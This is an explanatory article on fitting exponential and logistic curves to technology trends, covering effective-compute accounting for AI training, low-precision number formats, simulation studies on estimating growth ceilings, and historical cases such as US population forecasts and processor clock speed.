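# Logistic and exponential fits to technology trends, and the growth of effective compute in AI

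## Growth curves, curve fitting and how AI compute is counted

Many records of technical progress, from the speed of computer chips to the number of telephones in a country, rise for a time by a roughly constant percentage a year. Forecasters usually extend such a record with one of two curves. On an exponential curve, the percentage stays the same throughout the forecast. An S-curve rises much like an exponential at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling that it never passes. The choice matters a good deal in artificial intelligence (AI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such trends, estimates that the amount of computation used to train the largest systems has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, and many forecasters of AI progress assume that roughly this growth will continue. Judging that assumption requires some knowledge of the curves, how people fit them to data,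 and what they count as "compute".

### Two curves for one record

Take an invented machine whose output somebody measures once a year: 10 units in year 0, then 20, 40, 80 and 140.

The exponential curve has the formula

x = x₀ · e^(rt)

where x is the quantity at time t, x₀ is its value at time zero, e is the constant 2.718… and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is the t at which e^(rt) equals 2, which is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r (ln is the natural logarithm). It does not depend on x, so the step from 10 to 20 takes as long as the step from 10,000 to 20,000. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the curve is a straight line with slope r. The machine's first four readings double every year, which makes r 0.693. At that rate the fifth would have been 160.

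Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician, devised the logistic curve in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of room or food. It is the standard symmetric S-curve:

x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling and t₀ is the time of the inflection point, the moment when the absolute increase per year stops rising and starts to fall. At t = t₀ the exponent is zero, e⁰ is 1, and x is K/2, so a logistic curve stands at half its ceiling when it turns. Its growth equation shows why it bends:

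dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/K)

The left side is the increase per unit of time. While x is a small part of K, the bracket is close to 1 and the right side is approximately r · x, which gives exponential growth. As x nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The percentage growth rate, r(1 − x/K), falls from the start, but at 2 per cent of the ceiling it is still 98 per cent of r. Noise in real data would easily hide that difference.

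Forecasters also use two other S-curves. The Gompertz curve, which began as an actuary's formula for mortality, has its inflection point at about 37 per cent of the ceiling, so its growth slows down more gradually than it speeds up. The Richards curve, which includes the logistic as a special case, has an extra parameter that moves the inflection point up or down.

### Fitting the curves

Fitting a curve means choosing its parameters so that it passes as close as possible to the data. The usual method is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the data points and the curve's values.

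The result depends on whether one does this with the raw values or with their logarithms. Suppose a trial curve misses every reading of the invented machine by 10 per cent. On the raw scale it misses the first by 1 unit and the last by 14, and after squaring, the last reading counts 196 times as much as the first. On the logarithmic scale a 10 per cent miss is the same distance everywhere, so all five readings count equally. Here are both fits, next to one logistic curve that lies close to the same readings (K = 500, r = 0.742, t₀ = 5.27):

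| Year | Reading | Exponential, fitted to logarithms | Exponential, fitted to raw values | Logistic, ceiling 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.3 | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 40 | 38.9 | 40.9 | 40.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| 4 | 140 | 147.7 | 141.4 | 140.0 |
| 10 | none | 8,050 | 5,830 | 485 |

The fit to the raw readings comes within 1 per cent of the last reading but misses the first by 18 per cent. Its doubling time is 13.4 months, against 12.5 for the fit to logarithms, and by year 10 the two forecasts differ by more than 2,000 units. The logistic forecast is lower by a factor of more than ten. The five readings are too low on the S-curve to fix its ceiling, K, at 500. With r and t₀ adjusted, ceilings of 400 or 700 fit nearly as well.

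Whether to fit a curve to the raw numbers or to their logarithms depends on the kind of error in the data. SciPython's *Least-squares fitting to an exponential function* explains that a straight-line fit to logarithms gives more weight to small values, so in general it does not give the curve that best fits the original numbers, although the difference is usually smaller than the uncertainty in the parameters. MathWorks' *Pitfalls in Fitting Nonlinear Models by Transforming to Linearity* works through a case where the errors have about the same absolute size throughout. One of its thirty readings is 0.02, between neighbours of 2.30 and 1.33. That is an ordinary error on the raw scale, but its logarithm is −3.9, next to 0.8 and 0.3, and it pulls the whole line down. Data with this kind of error need a fit to the raw numbers.

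Most long technology records, by contrast, span several powers of ten, and an estimate may be off by a third whether the quantity is small or huge, so fitting to logarithms is the sensible default. But this gives the oldest readings, which are often the least reliable, as much weight as the newest, where a bend would first appear. In the table, the fit to logarithms is 5 per cent too high in year 4, and someone looking for a ceiling would want to know whether it is too high in year 5 as well.

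A logistic curve is harder to fit than an exponential because its ceiling, K, is usually what one is trying to find. If K were known, ln(x/(K − x)) would be linear in time, and the curve could be fitted just as easily. Without K, a computer has to search over three parameters at once, and the third lets the logistic fit noise in the data more closely.

### Operations, bits and number formats

Training an AI system consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers. A FLOP is one such operation on floating-point numbers. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures its speed in operations per second. Chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two FLOP, even when the hardware does both in one step, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, does the same.

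A bit is a single 0 or 1, and n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ values: 16 for four bits, 65,536 for sixteen. A floating-point number spends its bits on a sign, an exponent and a fraction (also called the mantissa), in a binary version of scientific notation:

value = (−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − bias)

The bias is a fixed offset that allows negative powers of two, and the leading 1 is not stored. The machine's last reading, 140, is 1.09375 × 2⁷. The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the exponent as controlling range and the fraction as controlling precision. Precision here means how finely the format divides the numbers within its range, but in hardware writing, and below, it more often means the number of bits per number.

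IEEE 754, the common standard for such numbers, dates from 1985. It at first defined only 32-bit and 64-bit formats and added a 16-bit one in 2008, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026). AI developers then moved to lower precision. BF16 is FP32 with most of the fraction cut off, which keeps the range but reduces precision. TF32, from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses 19 bits in arithmetic but still takes 32 in storage, according to *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026). The layouts and ranges below mostly follow *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing the exact arithmetic of graphics chips, and the rounding errors follow *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026).

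| Format | Sign / exponent / fraction bits | Largest value | Bound on rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.000006% |
| TF32 | 1 / 8 / 10 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.05% |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.4% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 6% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 12.5% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 | 25% |

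INT8, an integer format, has no exponent at all: its 256 values are evenly spaced whole numbers.

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. Chips represent larger numbers, such as 140, by multiplying these values by a scale factor that a block of neighbouring numbers shares. In the MXFP4 format, which *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) describes, 32 numbers share one 8-bit power of two. The conversion rule in *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) bases that power on the largest number in the block, which gives 32 for the five readings of the invented machine. Dividing by 32, rounding to the nearest FP4 value (ties go to the one whose last bit is 0) and multiplying back turns 10, 20, 40, 80 and 140 into 16, 16, 32, 64 and 128. FP8 in its E4M3 form would keep the first four readings exactly and turn 140 into 144. The scale factors also take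 space, so a "4-bit" number takes up 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 4.5 in NVFP4, NVIDIA's variant with blocks of 16, according to *MXCode* (2026).

This loss is tolerable because arithmetic with fewer bits is faster. It uses smaller circuits and moves less data, so a chip of a given size can do more operations per second. The speedup varies by number format and chip.

Speed also comes from transistors, the tiny switches that make up all these circuits. Transistor scaling is the gain from making them smaller and fitting more of them on a chip. In the version that The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on* treats as the familiar one, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors per chip doubles every two years. Circuit design is a separate source of speed. For example, a tensor core multiplies small matrices (grids of numbers) in one instruction. *How Much Progress Has There Been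 in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) counts tensor cores and 16-bit units as specialisation, a route to further improvement "at least temporarily". A single figure for a chip's peak speed combines the gains from transistors, number format and circuit design.

### From chips to effective compute

These pieces fit into one accounting identity:

effective compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip in the format used × utilisation × running time × algorithmic efficiency

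The product of the first four factors is physical compute, the number of operations performed. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on the real workload. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large training runs. Its worked example is an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for roughly 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100. The V100 peaks at 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP16, so with an assumed utilisation of 0.3, the physical compute comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

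The identity also gives utilisation when the compute is known. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days and performed 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. At peak speed those chips would have performed 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 20 per cent. If a developer has published a model's design, we can estimate physical compute without guessing the utilisation. For the usual kind of language model, it is about 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) × the number of training tokens (word fragments).

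Epoch AI does not adjust its compute counts for numerical precision. An FP16 operation and an FP32 operation each count as one FLOP, although FP32 is far more precise. A developer who switches to a format with twice the peak speed therefore doubles the physical compute counted, other things equal. If the coarser rounding makes the trained model worse, that loss has to be counted as lower algorithmic efficiency, the last factor, to keep the accounting consistent.

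Algorithmic efficiency is how little physical compute a method needs to reach a given performance, relative to a reference method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, call one algorithm twice as good as another if it gets the same result on a benchmark with half the compute. If a training run uses twice the FLOP of an earlier one and a method that needs half as many for the same result, it has four times the effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency is less well defined than the other four factors, such as the number of chips, because it depends on the test used to measure it. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* points out that better training data consisting mostly of computer code would show a larger gain on a programming test than on one of general knowledge. The efficiency ratio has no meaningful value if the older method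 could not do the task at any scale.

Some writers use "effective compute" to mean the speed of chips in low-precision formats on tensor cores, as opposed to their speed in plain FP32. That speed can rise severalfold with no change in training methods, and the identity already includes it in peak FLOP/s, so including it in efficiency too would count it twice. Below, "effective compute" always means physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and "peak speed" in a named format refers to the speed of chips.

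Since the factors multiply, so do their yearly growth factors. For the largest training runs since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and running time by 1.53. The product is 3.65. A direct fit to training compute gives 4.17, and Epoch AI attributes the gap to runs with incomplete data. The product excludes utilisation, which grew by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, an estimate based on only 22 models. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, 0.344 + 0.525 + 0.425 = 1.294, of which the number of chips accounts for 41 per cent. Dividing ln 2 by this sum gives a joint doubling time of about 6.4 months, though no single factor doubles in less than 15 months.

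The same addition of growth rates links the identity to the exponential and logistic curves. An exponential factor contributes a constant r to the total growth rate, while a logistic factor contributes r(1 − x/K), which falls to zero as x approaches K. Suppose a product has two factors: the invented machine's output, with its ceiling of 500, and a factor that doubles every year indefinitely. The product doubles about every 6 months at first, nearly every 7 months by year 4, and eventually every 12 months. On a logarithmic scale, its curve bends and then becomes straight again at a lower slope. It goes flat only if every factor stops growing.

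## What early data say about a ceiling, by calculation and simulation

How far a logistic curve has fallen behind exponential growth depends only on the fraction of its ceiling that it has reached. Write f for that fraction, so that f = x/K. Long before the inflection point, the logistic curve runs along the exponential

E = K · e^(r(t − t₀))

which has the same initial growth rate and never bends. Dividing the logistic formula by this matching exponential gives

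x / E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − f

A logistic curve that has reached a given fraction of its ceiling lies below its matching exponential by exactly that fraction. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, the logistic is 10 per cent below the exponential.

The same algebra gives the time left before the inflection point. The ratio f/(1 − f) equals e^(r(t − t₀)), so it doubles in every initial doubling time (ln 2 / r) and reaches 1 at the inflection point. At 10 per cent of the ceiling the ratio is 1/9, so the inflection point is log₂ 9, or about 3.2, initial doubling times away. The last column below shows the result of extending the present level at the initial growth rate for three doubling times.

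| Share of ceiling reached, and gap below the matching exponential | Initial doubling times left before the inflection point | Exponential forecast three doubling times ahead, relative to the logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 1.07 times |
| 5% | 4.2 | 1.35 times |
| 10% | 3.2 | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.4 times |
| 30% | 1.2 | 3.1 times |
| 50% | 0 | 4.5 times |

Many technology records contain errors of 10 per cent or more, so a gap of that size is hard to see. It is even harder to see in practice, because nobody knows the matching exponential. A forecaster has to fit an exponential to the readings, and the fit hides most of the bend by having a slightly lower growth rate. On the logistic curve with a ceiling of 500, for example, the invented machine's reading of 140 in year 4 is 28 per cent of the ceiling. The matching exponential would have reached 195 by then, about 39 per cent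 above the reading, but the exponential fitted to logarithms was only about 5 per cent above it.

### A ceiling estimated from a few readings

A second invented machine, whose true curve is known, has a ceiling of 1,000 units. Its output doubles every year at first, and it is read once a year for eight years, until it reaches 100. Without error, the readings are 0.87, 1.7, 3.5, 6.9, 13.7, 27.0, 52.6 and 100. An exponential fitted to their logarithms has a doubling time of 12.2 months. The fit is 3.5 per cent too high at the last reading and within 2 per cent of each of the others.

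Three exact, evenly spaced readings a, b and c are enough to fix a logistic ceiling, because 1/x on a logistic curve is a constant, 1/K, plus a term that decays exponentially. The formula is

K = (1/a − 2/b + 1/c) / (1/(ac) − 1/b²)

The fourth, sixth and eighth readings, 6.897, 27.03 and 100, give 1,000, as they should. Rounding the first two to 6.9 and 27.0 already moves the answer to 1,043. An error in the last reading does far more damage:

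| Last reading | Error | Ceiling of the logistic through the three readings |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10% | 339 |
| 95 | −5% | 518 |
| 100 | none | 1,000 |
| 105 | +5% | about 6,700 |
| 110 | +10% | none |

In the bottom row growth between the readings speeds up, and no logistic curve with a positive ceiling passes through them.

Even with all eight readings, the estimated ceiling is very uncertain. If each reading has an independent error of about 10 per cent, a standard approximation puts the middle two-thirds of the estimated ceilings between roughly 350 and infinity. In about three records out of ten, the best logistic fit is an exponential, with no ceiling. Discarding those records as failed fits leaves a median ceiling a little under 600, well below the true 1,000, even though nothing was wrong with the fitting.

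### What the simulations found

Published experiments with larger samples show much the same thing. John D. Cook, in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025), drew 16 points at random times from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and an inflection point at time 0, and added errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. He planned to repeat this 1,000 times and report the range of fitted ceilings. The software failed to produce a fit with points between times −5 and −2, and again with points up to the inflection point. With points up to time 2, where the curve has reached 88 per cent of its ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With points up to time 3, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

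Cook's noise is large relative to the early points. The true curve is 0.12 at time −2 and below 0.01 at time −5, so an error of 0.05 obscures much of the data. Proportional errors, which are more typical of technology records, would leave the early growth rate clearer. One reader of Cook's post fitted 10,000 points from the left tail with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters chosen in advance. The fit estimated the growth rate well, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.91 to 1.01. Even with this many points, the ceiling and the inflection point remained poorly determined, because a higher ceiling with a later inflection point produces almost the same left tail.

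Biologists have met the same problem in models of growing cell populations. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) tests it with a profile likelihood, which fixes the ceiling at a series of values and refits the other parameters each time to see how good the best fit is. Twenty-two synthetic observations from the first five days of growth could not determine the ceiling. Replacing the logistic with more detailed mechanistic models did not help, because the data could not determine their extra parameters either. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) extends the data to the middle of the curve, where the ceiling is identifiable in principle, and still finds an extremely wide confidence region for it. The same early and middle observations estimated the growth rate and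 starting level better than an equal number spread over the whole curve.

In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) tried to improve the estimate by supplying the true growth rate. They took five points from the same curve as Cook's, at times −5 to −1 and with the same size of error, and repeated the experiment 500 times. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 (standard deviation 0.14) when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 (standard deviation 0.19) when it was supplied. They conclude that knowing the dynamics gives better estimates, and the average is indeed closer to the true ceiling of 1. But the spread is larger, and if it describes the variation between repetitions, the typical error is about 0.18 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it. Their prior also spread the ceiling evenly between 0 and 2, so its average was correct before they used any data, which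 makes five early points look more informative than they are.

### Ceilings that come out too low

Several authors report that estimated ceilings are mostly too low. Van den Bulte and Lilien, in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, report that the ceiling estimated with the Bass model is often close to the number of adopters in the last period of the data. The Bass model is an S-curve that marketing researchers use for the spread of new products. Sandberg and colleagues found something similar when they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic. The estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast, and moved forward with it, until the real one arrived. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so these forecasts put the ceiling at about twice the current level.

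The most detailed measurements come from *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis by Wagenvoort (2026). He simulated 10,000 records for each stage of growth. Each record had 50 yearly readings from a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.3 a year, and errors of about 10 per cent in the early phase. He fitted the records both by searching for the K that brought ln(x/(K − x)) closest to a straight line and by applying least squares to the raw readings.

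With 5 per cent of the curve observed, the median ceiling from the transformed fits was 0.4 times the true one, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.2 and 0.55 times. The raw fits had a better median, 0.7, but the middle half ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. The median transformed fit placed the inflection point 7 years ahead, when it was 10 years away. Both methods underestimated the ceiling until the data covered 30 to 40 per cent of the curve, but their estimates of the growth rate were nearly right throughout.

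Wagenvoort attributes the bias to the shape of S-curves and to seeing only their first part. His checks suggest that the fitting method and the noise also matter. When he used errors of 10 per cent of each reading and fitted the logarithms, the estimates were approximately unbiased even early on, and he had to raise the errors to 25 per cent to get a comparable underestimate. That agrees with the calculation for the second machine, where the median is about right if one includes the fits that have no ceiling. A downward bias is therefore common but not inevitable, and it applies to the median. The average of the raw fits was far too high because a few of them had enormous ceilings.

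He also proposes a correction, a parametric bootstrap, which uses a fitted model to generate artificial data and measures how badly the fitting method does on them. It works as follows:

1. Fit the real record and keep the estimated growth rate and noise, which are roughly right even early on.
2. Simulate many records with that growth rate and noise and a known ceiling, cut off at different stages of growth.
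3. Fit each of them, and work out the average ratio of estimated to true ceiling at each stage.
4. Find the stage at which the simulated fits place the inflection point as far from the last reading as the real fit does.
5. Divide the real ceiling estimate by the ratio for that stage, then refit the other parameters.

In the simulations, the correction moved the median estimate of the ceiling at 5 per cent of the curve from 0.4 to about 1.0 times the true value, with the middle half of estimates between 0.6 and 1.25. This is a large improvement, but the conditions were favourable because the simulated noise had exactly the form that the correction assumes. The correction performed worse when the noise doubled. Wagenvoort estimates that the noise in the record of solar power capacity is about five times that of the main simulations, and his records of electric-car adoption have only 15 readings.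 He presents his corrected forecasts for both as demonstrations of the method.

### When the form of the slowdown is unknown

So far the forecaster has at least known that the curve was logistic. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this assumption hides the larger difficulty. They write growth as

dx/dt = r · H(x) · x

where H is the damping, a factor that starts at 1 and falls to zero as x approaches the ceiling. The logistic curve is the special case H = 1 − x/K, in which damping begins at once and increases in a straight line. Nothing obliges a real process to slow down in that way.

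Their counterexample is H = min(1, 2 − 2x/K), which applies no damping until x reaches half the ceiling, so growth up to that point is purely exponential. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 therefore coincide until the lowest one reaches half its ceiling, and even unlimited, error-free data from before then could not tell them apart. They also draw curves that agree up to the inflection point and then level off at different heights, so a forecaster who has seen the inflection point still needs some reason to think the curve is symmetric to infer the ceiling from it.

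In practice, this can happen when adopters fall into different groups. The early buyers of a technology may be enthusiasts, whose behaviour is a poor guide to that of the majority who would have to buy it later. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in a population where a tenth of the people differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Two quite different settings produced the same case numbers for 18 days, after which the numbers diverged sharply.

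This also weakens the one firm conclusion that early data seem to allow, which is a minimum for the ceiling. If eight yearly readings like those of the second machine lie exactly on an exponential, and each may be off by about 10 per cent, a logistic ceiling lower than about 3.3 times the last reading is unlikely at the usual 5 per cent level. With the delayed damping above, the ceiling could be as low as twice the last reading. If growth can stop abruptly, the ceiling could be the last reading itself.

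Simulation cannot show which of these curves a real technology follows. Cook and Wagenvoort both generated their data from an S-curve they had chosen, so their results measure how well a forecaster recovers a curve when its family is known. These results are best cases, because a forecaster with real data has the same trouble estimating the parameters and may also have the wrong family.

### Why measures of fit settle little

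R², the share of variation that a fit explains, is useless for choosing between a logistic and an exponential curve. An exponential fitted to the logarithms of the second machine's error-free data has an R² of 0.9999, although the true curve has a ceiling.

Model-selection scores are a stricter test because they penalize extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 points per parameter to a measure of misfit, and the model with the lowest total is chosen. For a fit to logarithms with errors of known size, the misfit is the sum of the squared residuals divided by the square of the error size. A logistic curve has one more parameter than an exponential, so it must reduce the misfit by more than 2 points to be chosen. With errors of 10 per cent, the real bend in the second machine's eight readings accounts for about a quarter of a point of that reduction, and the rest has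 to come from chance errors in the readings.

AIC would therefore select the logistic for about 18 per cent of such records, compared with about 8 per cent of records from a machine with no ceiling. Selecting the exponential is by far the most likely result in both cases, so it hardly changes the odds that a ceiling exists. With twenty readings over the same period, the 18 per cent rises to about 27. For AIC to select the logistic four times out of five, one would need some 160 readings, or errors of about 2 per cent. The Bayesian information criterion favours the exponential even more, because its penalty for each parameter is the logarithm of the number of readings, which is 2.1 points for eight readings and 3 for twenty.

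Waiting for later data makes the logistic much easier to identify. If the eight yearly readings end at the inflection point instead of at 10 per cent of the ceiling, AIC selects the logistic about 94 per cent of the time. With errors of 30 per cent, however, it does so only a third of the time, even when the readings end at the inflection point.

Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam reached a similar conclusion in 1998 after simulating data from known processes. In a passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, they wrote that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". Wagenvoort points out that fit is an even less reliable guide when someone tries many curves and publishes the best one, because some of its apparent accuracy comes from having tried so many.

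These calculations also assume that each error is independent of the last. Measurement errors may be, but a bad year for investment usually leaves a technology behind its old trend in the following years too. Suppose yearly growth varies randomly by about 10 per cent and the deviations accumulate. After 20 years the record will typically be about 45 per cent away from its original trend (10 per cent times the square root of 20), even without a ceiling. A run of good years followed by weak ones then looks like the start of an S-curve, and a score that assumes independent errors will too often indicate a ceiling. Working with yearly growth rates removes the accumulation, but the remaining signal is faint. In its last year the second machine grew by 90 per cent instead of 100, a difference no larger than an ordinary fluctuation.

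### The case for fitting S-curves anyway

Theodore Modis, a forecaster who estimates that he has fitted more than 15,000 logistic curves to historical data, accepts much of this criticism. He thinks it rules out careless use of S-curves but leaves the method sound. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) says logistic growth requires something that can multiply, a niche of finite capacity, and competition for a limited resource. What is growing must also stay the same throughout, so he considers the Soviet Union a better subject for a logistic curve than the United States, whose population kept changing through immigration. Even when these conditions can't be established in advance, he considers it reasonable to infer logistic growth if the data already fit a large section of an S-curve.

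When these conditions hold, the errors are manageable. If the data cover about half the curve and each reading is uncertain by about 10 per cent, Modis puts the error in the ceiling at ±20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The figure comes from his simulations with Alain Debecker. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* describes about 35,000 simulated fits and gives tables for other combinations of noise and coverage.

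Modis acknowledges the low-ceiling bias and says that every fitting program has it. To counter it, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data, usually giving recent readings more weight, and keeps the highest ceiling that still seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later, which he says was within the expected error.

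The defence is persuasive for a process whose niche can be measured independently, such as the share of households that own a telephone, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. It is weaker when the ceiling is unknown, because the ±20 per cent applies to data that cover half the curve, and nobody can tell whether the data do so without knowing the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues raise the same objection to a rule from epidemic forecasting that predictions become reliable above a third of the ceiling, and the work that proposed the rule badly underestimated its own ceilings. Modis also holds that niches always fill up under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that already occurred during the period of the data. The law is therefore hard to refute, because a forecaster can attribute a failed forecast to unprecedented circumstances.

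Choosing what to plot also requires judgement. Modis fitted both Microsoft's quarterly revenue and its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026) argues that the main problem is usually how people interpret S-curves, for instance when they treat total stocks, yearly additions and market shares as interchangeable. It also argues that overconfident fits are especially likely for technologies in their formative phase. History can supply some of the information missing from early data. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) assembles 120 records of mature technologies for this purpose.

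### Is an exponential good enough for now?

Forecasters who distrust S-curve fits often use an exponential instead. Some critics reject this on principle. They argue that no growth lasts forever, so an exponential chart omits something that is certain to happen and leads people to make bad decisions. Ending the chart before the growth ends, they say, does not protect anyone who has to act on the forecast. The usual reply is that an exponential is a local approximation, like the rule that a spring's force is proportional to its stretch. That rule is useful even to people who don't know where the spring will break, and a made-up breaking point would only add an error.

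How long an exponential stays close to a logistic depends on the doubling time. At 10 per cent of a logistic ceiling, an exponential that starts from the present level and keeps the initial growth rate is 10 per cent too high after one doubling time, 30 per cent after two and 70 per cent after three. The critics' objection therefore matters little over one doubling. Over five or six, using the exponential means assuming that the ceiling is far away, which is as much a claim about the ceiling as fitting an S-curve is.

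Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), attacks a different habit, assuming that a trend must bend soon because it must bend eventually. His examples of bends that forecasters announced too early include a fit to the length of tasks that AI systems can do. He says it is best to understand the process behind a trend. For anyone who doesn't, he proposes Lindy's law as a default, which means expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, he estimates that the present growth in AI will last another seven years, with a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two.

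The 22 per cent comes from a formula in which a trend of age T has a T/(T + s) chance of surviving another s years. The median remaining life is therefore T, and a seven-year-old trend has a 7/9 chance of surviving two more years, which leaves a 22 per cent chance that it ends sooner. The formula assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment of its life. Sandberg and colleagues urge caution when using such reasoning to estimate dates. They warn against using it to estimate levels, because a process that follows an S-curve spends most of its time near zero or near its ceiling and very little halfway up. Even for dates, the result depends heavily on the chosen start date, and Alexander calls his choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. Counting from 2012 would raise the median remaining life to 14 years and cut the chance that the trend ends within two years to 12.5 per cent.

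## Where past technologies levelled off and how forecasts of them fared

Historical records are a harder test than the simulations, whose outcomes were set in advance, because the forecasters could not know which curve a technology was following.

### Four cases

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the American census counts from 1790 to 1910. Their final curve passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, and those three counts determine its ceiling of 197.27 million people. A 1910 count 1 per cent higher would have raised the ceiling to 203 million.

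| Year | Curve of 1920 (millions) | Refit of 1940 (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 106.1 | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | |

The forecast did very well for twenty years. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, found it 1.6 per cent too high for 1920, 0.3 per cent too low for 1930 and 3.7 per cent too high for 1940. They fitted a second curve to all the counts up to 1940, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million, and declined to say which curve would do better in 1950. The older curve was closer, though both were too low. The population passed both ceilings in the 1960s, and by 2000 it was 43 per cent above the 1920 curve's ceiling. Texas A&M University's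 *U.S. Population Data*, which lists the later counts, fits a logistic curve to all the counts up to 2000 and gets a ceiling of 442.5 million.

Pearl and colleagues had always made their forecast conditional on there being no "serious or cataclysmic alteration of the conditions" of earlier growth. The post-war baby boom may count as such an alteration, but nobody can check this condition in advance, and nothing in the counts up to 1910 pointed to the boom. The 1910 count was 47 per cent of the predicted ceiling, so by Modis's rule for half-complete curves the ceiling should have been right to within about 20 per cent.

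Processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second, levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot to cool. Intel sold its first Pentium processors at up to 66 MHz in 1993 and a Pentium 4 at 3.8 GHz in late 2004, a doubling every two years. Another twenty years at that pace would have led to almost 4,000 GHz. The fastest desktop processors of 2024 reached about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts. A chip's power consumption, and so its heat, rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. For decades engineers had lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, but by the mid-2000s the transistors leaked so much current that engineers could not lower the voltage much further.

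Transistors kept shrinking. That Pentium 4 had about 125 million, while Apple's M1 of 2020 had 16 billion and a clock speed of only 3.2 GHz. Designers used the extra transistors for more cores and specialised circuits. In 2004 the trends in clock speed and transistor count both looked like Moore's law, and someone who extrapolated the transistor count would have been roughly right for another sixteen years.

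The airspeed record rose as new engine technologies replaced old ones. It stood at 41 km/h in 1906, and a propeller aircraft with a piston engine raised it to 755 km/h in 1939. A jet reached 975 km/h in 1945, and in 1976 the SR-71, an American spy plane, set the present record of about 3,530 km/h. Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, counts three or four generations of engines and attributes the last record to ramjets, which use the aircraft's speed instead of a compressor to compress the air. The SR-71 actually had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at top speed. The record's growth slowed long before it stopped, from about 9 per cent a year up to 1939 to about 4 per cent a year from then until 1976.

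Physics was only part of the reason the record levelled off. The X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, flew at more than 7,200 km/h in 1967, but it doesn't count for this record. Alexander attributes the levelling off to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. The ceiling therefore depends on which aircraft one counts and on what people were willing to pay for.

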